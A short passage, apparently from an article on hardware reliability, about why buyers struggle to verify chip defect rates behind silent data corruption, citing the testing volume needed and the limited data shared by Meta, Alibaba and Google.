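Even a clear limit on defects would be difficult for most buyers to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a chip's defect rate is below 10 per million, a buyer would have to test about 300,000 chips, using tests that catch every defect, and find none defective. Only manufacturers and the largest operators handle that many chips of one design. A smaller buyer would need their data, but Meta keeps its defect rates confidential, Alibaba does not name its manufacturer, and Google publishes rates without identifying the chips.

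Without such data, it is also hard to decide how much testing is worthwhile. On SIGARCH's blog, Computer Architecture Today, Gizopoulos praises Meta and Google for sharing their findings and bringing other OCP members into the discussion, but argues that decisions about protection and its cost cannot be easy until researchers can reliably bound the rate of silent errors.
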